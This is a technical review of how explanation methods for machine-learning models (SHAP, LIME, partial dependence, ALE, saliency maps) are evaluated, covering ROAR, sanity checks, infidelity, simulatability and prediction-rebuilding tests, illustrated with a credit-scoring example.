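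A model can have more than one correct explanation, even when its complete formula is known. For an applicant with a declared debt of 2 and a credit-file value of 1, five treatments of missing features gave five different pairs of Shapley values under f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)², all correctly calculated. A test therefore has to measure agreement with a particular aspect of the model, and the ranking of methods can depend on which aspect is chosen.

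Many researchers have barely tested their explanation methods. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 300 papers that proposed such methods. A third offered only anecdotes as evidence, and one in seven included a user study. The paper's own example is a neural network that predicts diabetes. For one patient, body mass index counted against diabetes according to SHAP but in favor of it according to integrated gradients.

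### Models with known answers

The most direct test uses a model whose workings the tester already knows. It is particularly good at catching software mistakes. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME package stores the coefficients for a regression model twice, once with the signs reversed, and that the reversed copy is the more obvious one to read. They now run LIME on a model whose output rises with one feature and check that the feature's coefficient is positive.

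The tester still has to decide what the known answer is. Some benchmarks treat the coefficients of a linear model as the correct explanation of every prediction. Take the model 0.7x1 + 0.3x2, where both features average zero, and a case at (0.2, 2). The interventional Shapley values are 0.14 and 0.6, so x2 contributes more to this prediction. A benchmark that ranks the features by coefficient would mark these values as wrong. Rawal and colleagues add that scores based only on rank and sign don't distinguish a model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with 0.99 and 0.98.

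Models whose correct explanations are known can also show whether a test is reliable. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) checked four fidelity measures on decision trees, where the correct explanation can be read from the model. Selbæk and Hammer cite this work as evidence that several widely used measures give wrong scores even for these transparent models.

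*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for testing explanations of trained text classifiers. The tester plants a word that reveals the label, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. The tester has to confirm that the model uses the word because it may not have learned the link between the word and the label. A method that finds one conspicuous word could still fail on a model that combines hundreds of weak signals.

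### Deletion and infidelity scores

When the correct explanation is unknown, testers often change the input and measure how the output changes. A *deletion* test removes features in order of attribution and records how quickly the prediction falls. An *insertion* test starts from an uninformative input and adds the features back. Both results depend on the value that replaces a missing feature. For the applicant at (2, 1), replacing the credit file with its average gives (2, 0), where the gap between the two measures of debt is about 4.5 times its usual standard deviation. The test would then compare the explanation with a prediction that the model extrapolated beyond its training data.

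*Infidelity* asks whether the attributions predict the size of each change. It is

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds the results. The formula treats attributions as slopes, so someone testing Shapley values first has to divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline. With a baseline of zero, the applicant's Shapley values of 4 and 0 become slopes of 2 and 0. The gradient of f at the same point is (3, −1).

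| Change to the input | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the Shapley slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Small random noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.0012 | 0.0212 |
| Setting x1, x2 or both to zero, equally often | 6 | 2.67 |

Lower scores are better, so the gradient scores best under small changes and the Shapley slopes score best under large ones. Both results are correct. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a suitable choice of changes can make a perturbation score reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives that method a perfect score.

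A measure called AXE tests explanations using only real rows. It takes the few features with the largest attributions, finds the cases most similar to the applicant on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the applicant. AXE detected every false explanation in tests of *fairwashing*, in which a model discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate.

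Like other methods that use only observed data, AXE can reward an explanation for listing a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model uses. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose credit file shows above-average debt and ignores the debt applicants declare. An explanation that lists only declared debt would still score about 86% at a correlation of 0.9, because applicants who declare similar amounts usually get the same decision. If declared debt exactly matched the file, the wrong explanation would score as well as the right one. When other features closely track a protected trait, AXE is therefore less conclusive than its record on fairwashing suggests.

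### Retraining without the features

A drop in accuracy after deletion can mean that the deleted features mattered, or only that the model had never seen such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two. (This is Sara Hooker, not Giles Hooker, who studied permutation importance.) Their procedure, published in 2019 and known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain", works on images:

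1. Compute an attribution for every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages. The method whose removals do the most damage gets the best score.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the drop without retraining came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

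By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features, which may differ from what the original model used. In Sara Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration, only four of 16 features carry the signal, but all 16 share a source of noise. Deleting the other 12 without retraining quickly reduced accuracy, while retraining restored it. Hooker and colleagues count the drop as an error of the older test, which doesn't retrain the model. But those 12 features help a linear model subtract the shared noise, so the drop was at least partly a correct description of the original model.

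Later work found other problems. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that several studies criticised the fixed replacement value, and that one of them led to a revised test called ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that blurring an attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and its ROAD score in 78. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model.

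Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a solid patch lowers a model's accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels. In photographs of birds, a retrained model was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same total size was removed.

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample that doesn't involve images. The outcome equals the first of two coin flips, and some models use the first flip while others use the second. An explanation that always selects the first flip contains no information about which model it describes. But it gets a better ROAR score than one that correctly selects the flip each model uses, because removing the first flip always destroys the information about the outcome.

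### Randomising the model

A more modest test is to check whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same when the network has learned nothing useful can't be explaining what the original network learned.

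Gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This method discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. Its maps hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was randomized, but the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original signs.

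For a while, people used these tests to decide which methods to discard. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. When images contained two objects and the network had to classify only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also explained why a good map should sometimes stay similar when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map assigns it no importance before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the change in output, guided backpropagation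 beat the gradient methods, although it had failed the original test.

The test is still used, but in a smaller role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one diagnostic among several, and its results depend heavily on the similarity measure. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, the paper's maps were almost identical to the originals by two measures but only about half as similar by a third measure.

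When partial dependence (PD), accumulated local effects (ALE) and SHAP values are computed by querying the model, they can't be insensitive to it in the way guided backpropagation is. Baniecki and colleagues added noise to networks' weights and found that ALE curves often changed little. Binder's argument still applies to this experiment, because whether the result counts against ALE depends on how much the noise changed the predictions on real rows.

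### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation should help someone predict what the model will do, a property called *simulatability*. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates. In one version, students saw 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They repeated the task after seeing explanations for the same 16 cases. The model was wrong on half the new cases, so giving the true answer would match its output only half the time. In a second version, students predicted what the model would do after a change to a case.

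LIME raised accuracy on census income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, but made almost no difference on film reviews. Of the other four methods, only the one that compares a case with typical examples clearly helped, and only with predicting the effect of changes. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one would come out positive by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so two positive results are weak evidence. The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped, so asking people whether they like an explanation may be a poor way to judge it.

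*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews similar studies and finds mostly the same pattern. In one, for example, highlighting image regions didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures.

Human studies are slow, so some researchers now use language models, instead of people, to predict the explained model's outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the language models largely bypass the explanations. On several data sets, one language model agreed with the explained model more than 70% of the time when given only a description of the task, without examples or explanations. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. Adding explanations did little to raise the agreement. The language model was apparently solving the task itself and making some of the same mistakes as the explained model.

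Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. With these labels, the best-scoring explanation only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using more cases that the explained model gets wrong.

### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer's test, from September 2026, uses a calculation in place of a person. It takes each feature's effect from the explanation, adds the effects to the average prediction, and measures how closely the total matches the model's output on unseen rows. The test fits only the overall level, so a flexible learner can't compensate for a bad explanation.

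PD and ALE already provide a curve for each feature. For SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer sort the explained cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin. LIME gives slopes, so they first multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean, then bin and average the results in the same way.

They used 13 real data sets and 9 synthetic designs, and four model families: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which here draw smooth boundaries. They repeated each combination on 20 random splits, with three-quarters of the rows for training. These are the average R² values against the model's own predictions on the real data:

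| Method | Effects added as they are | Curve values shuffled | Curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PD | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The middle column gives the scores after shuffling the values along each curve, as a check on the test itself. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. Every score fell below zero, so an explanation needs real information about the model to score well. LIME's score fell least because its curves are too flat, and nearly flat curves add up to roughly the average prediction.

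SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 real data sets, while PD and ALE were too close to separate. Most of SHAP's lead over PD comes from differences in the curves' scale, since multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient reduces the lead from 0.096 to 0.018.

The order reversed on the five synthetic designs with independent features, where PD beat SHAP in all five, though only by 0.005. This agrees with the theorem that summed PD curves are the best additive summary when features are independent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence between features, because real data differ from the synthetic designs in many other ways, and Selbæk and Hammer don't report the same contrast for their correlated designs.

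The running example suggests that SHAP's advantage comes from which rows enter the average. Binning averages the interventional SHAP values of x1 over applicants who actually declare similar amounts, as in the SHAP dependence plot, and under f this gives the ALE curve. Averaging over all credit files would instead give the PD curve, apart from a constant. On these data, the summed curves would therefore score 0.96 with binning and −0.87 with all files, and the difference would be due entirely to the choice of rows.

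To test whether binning favours SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions, with no explanation involved. The result scored 0.781 after rescaling, below every method except LIME, and they conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions. The control shows that binning predictions isn't enough to match SHAP's score, but it doesn't show how SHAP would score without binning.

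The PD average also makes PD look somewhat better than it is. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real data set because PD did so badly on one of the models for that data set that this single result dominated the averages. They disclose the omission and acknowledge that this was the clearest real case of the failure their theory predicts.

### Some scores prefer damaged explanations

A measure of quality should at least score an intact explanation higher than a damaged copy. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled them, and recorded how often each measure scored the original higher. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

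| Measure | Moderate noise | Shuffled curve | Average of all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes most when the group's attributions are largest. It did about as well as the new test, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that theirs is better. Infidelity usually gave the shuffled curve a better score. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its reliance on the sizes of attributions, which shuffling preserves. Their version of infidelity used small random changes, so it might do better with a different kind of change.

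Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features at random, which looks like concentration. These scores help in choosing an explanation that people can read, but a better score is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions when the input moves slightly, may have done well only because the damage was noise and shuffling, both of which make curves jagged. Halving the height of every curve would have given the damaged version a better score than the original, because smaller changes in the attributions score better and a completely flat explanation gets a perfect score.

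### The refitting check

Rescaling the PD curves also serves as the warning of feature dependence described earlier, and takes only one extra regression. To see how well it works, Selbæk and Hammer measured the improvement in R², as a percentage of the original value, on synthetic data with known correlations:

| Correlation | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Neural network |
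|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.1% to 0.3% | −0.4% to 0.1% | −0.3% to 0.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.60 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 18% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 7.1% | 38% | 59% |

The improvement grows with the correlation, but its size also depends a lot on the model. At a correlation of 0.85, the neural network's summed curves had an R² of 0.54 before rescaling, while the forest's had 0.91. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the network extrapolates to extreme values in the empty regions and a forest can't, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the check detects distorted curves more than dependence, and the distortion is arguably what an analyst needs to know about.

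The forest's results at zero correlation mean that "no improvement" isn't the right reference point for every model. An analyst can find the right one by running the same kind of model on simulated data with independent features.

In Selbæk and Hammer's tests on real data sets, rescaling the curves raised PD's R² from 0.702 to 0.805, an improvement of about 15%. This suggests that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by more than the 1–2% they report for correlations typical of real data.

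### What an additive score can't see

A low score may come from interactions in the model rather than from a bad explanation. Fitting a flexible additive model to the black box's predictions shows how high a score an additive explanation could get.

An explanation can score high and still be wrong about which features the model uses. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, where x1 is declared debt and x2 comes from the credit file, and an explanation gives x1 a slope of 2 and x2 a flat line. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the explanation would score 0.95 even though it shows the credit file having no effect. The score is high because it measures agreement on realistic rows, where declared debt closely tracks the credit file.

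The score is also weak evidence about any one applicant's attributions, because binning averages them with other applicants'. Using the raw SHAP values wouldn't help. They always add up to the prediction, so an invented set with the right total would match just as well. The score doesn't measure readability either, so an explanation that spread its information across 40 curves could score well and be useless to a loan officer.

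### A procedure for checking one claim

Each test has blind spots, so it makes sense to check the specific claim someone wants to make. Suppose a validator has drafted the sentence "declaring slightly more debt raises an applicant's score" about the model f.

1. State the question precisely. Here it concerns the model in use, real applicants, and a small change in declared debt with the credit file left alone. It isn't about what causes default.
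2. Measure how many of the queried inputs are off-distribution. Setting everyone's declared debt to 2 pairs it with an unusual credit file for about 84% of applicants. With many features, one can compare each altered row's distance to the nearest real row with the distances between real rows.
3. Compare PD with ALE, using several numbers of bins for ALE. Between 0 and 2, the PD curve rises by 6 and the ALE curve by 2.4. Below −0.5, PD falls as declared debt increases while ALE still rises. The validator can't rely on either curve yet.
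4. Inspect the spread of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Their slopes have a standard deviation of 2 over all credit files, and 0.87 among applicants who declare the same amount. The interaction therefore affects realistic cases too.
5. Rebuild the predictions on unseen rows. The summed PD curves score −0.87 and the summed ALE curves 0.96, against 0.98 for the best additive summary. Rescaling raises the PD score to 0.34, another sign that those curves are distorted.
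6. Refit on new samples. For a model already in use, this means redrawing the curves from different rows. With 1,000 rows, the PD rise of 6 has a standard error of only about 0.13, so its disagreement with ALE isn't sampling error. A scientist making a claim about the world would also retrain the model, perhaps 15 times.
7. Query the model directly on the claim. Add 0.1 to each real applicant's declared debt, rerun the model and count the scores that fall.

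For f, the score falls for about 11% of applicants, so the drafted sentence is false as a general statement. These applicants' credit files show at least 0.55 more debt than they declared. The ALE curve rises across the whole range of the data, so it does not reveal this group. The PD curve falls at low values, but that would lead the validator to look for people who declare little debt rather than people who declare much less than their file shows.
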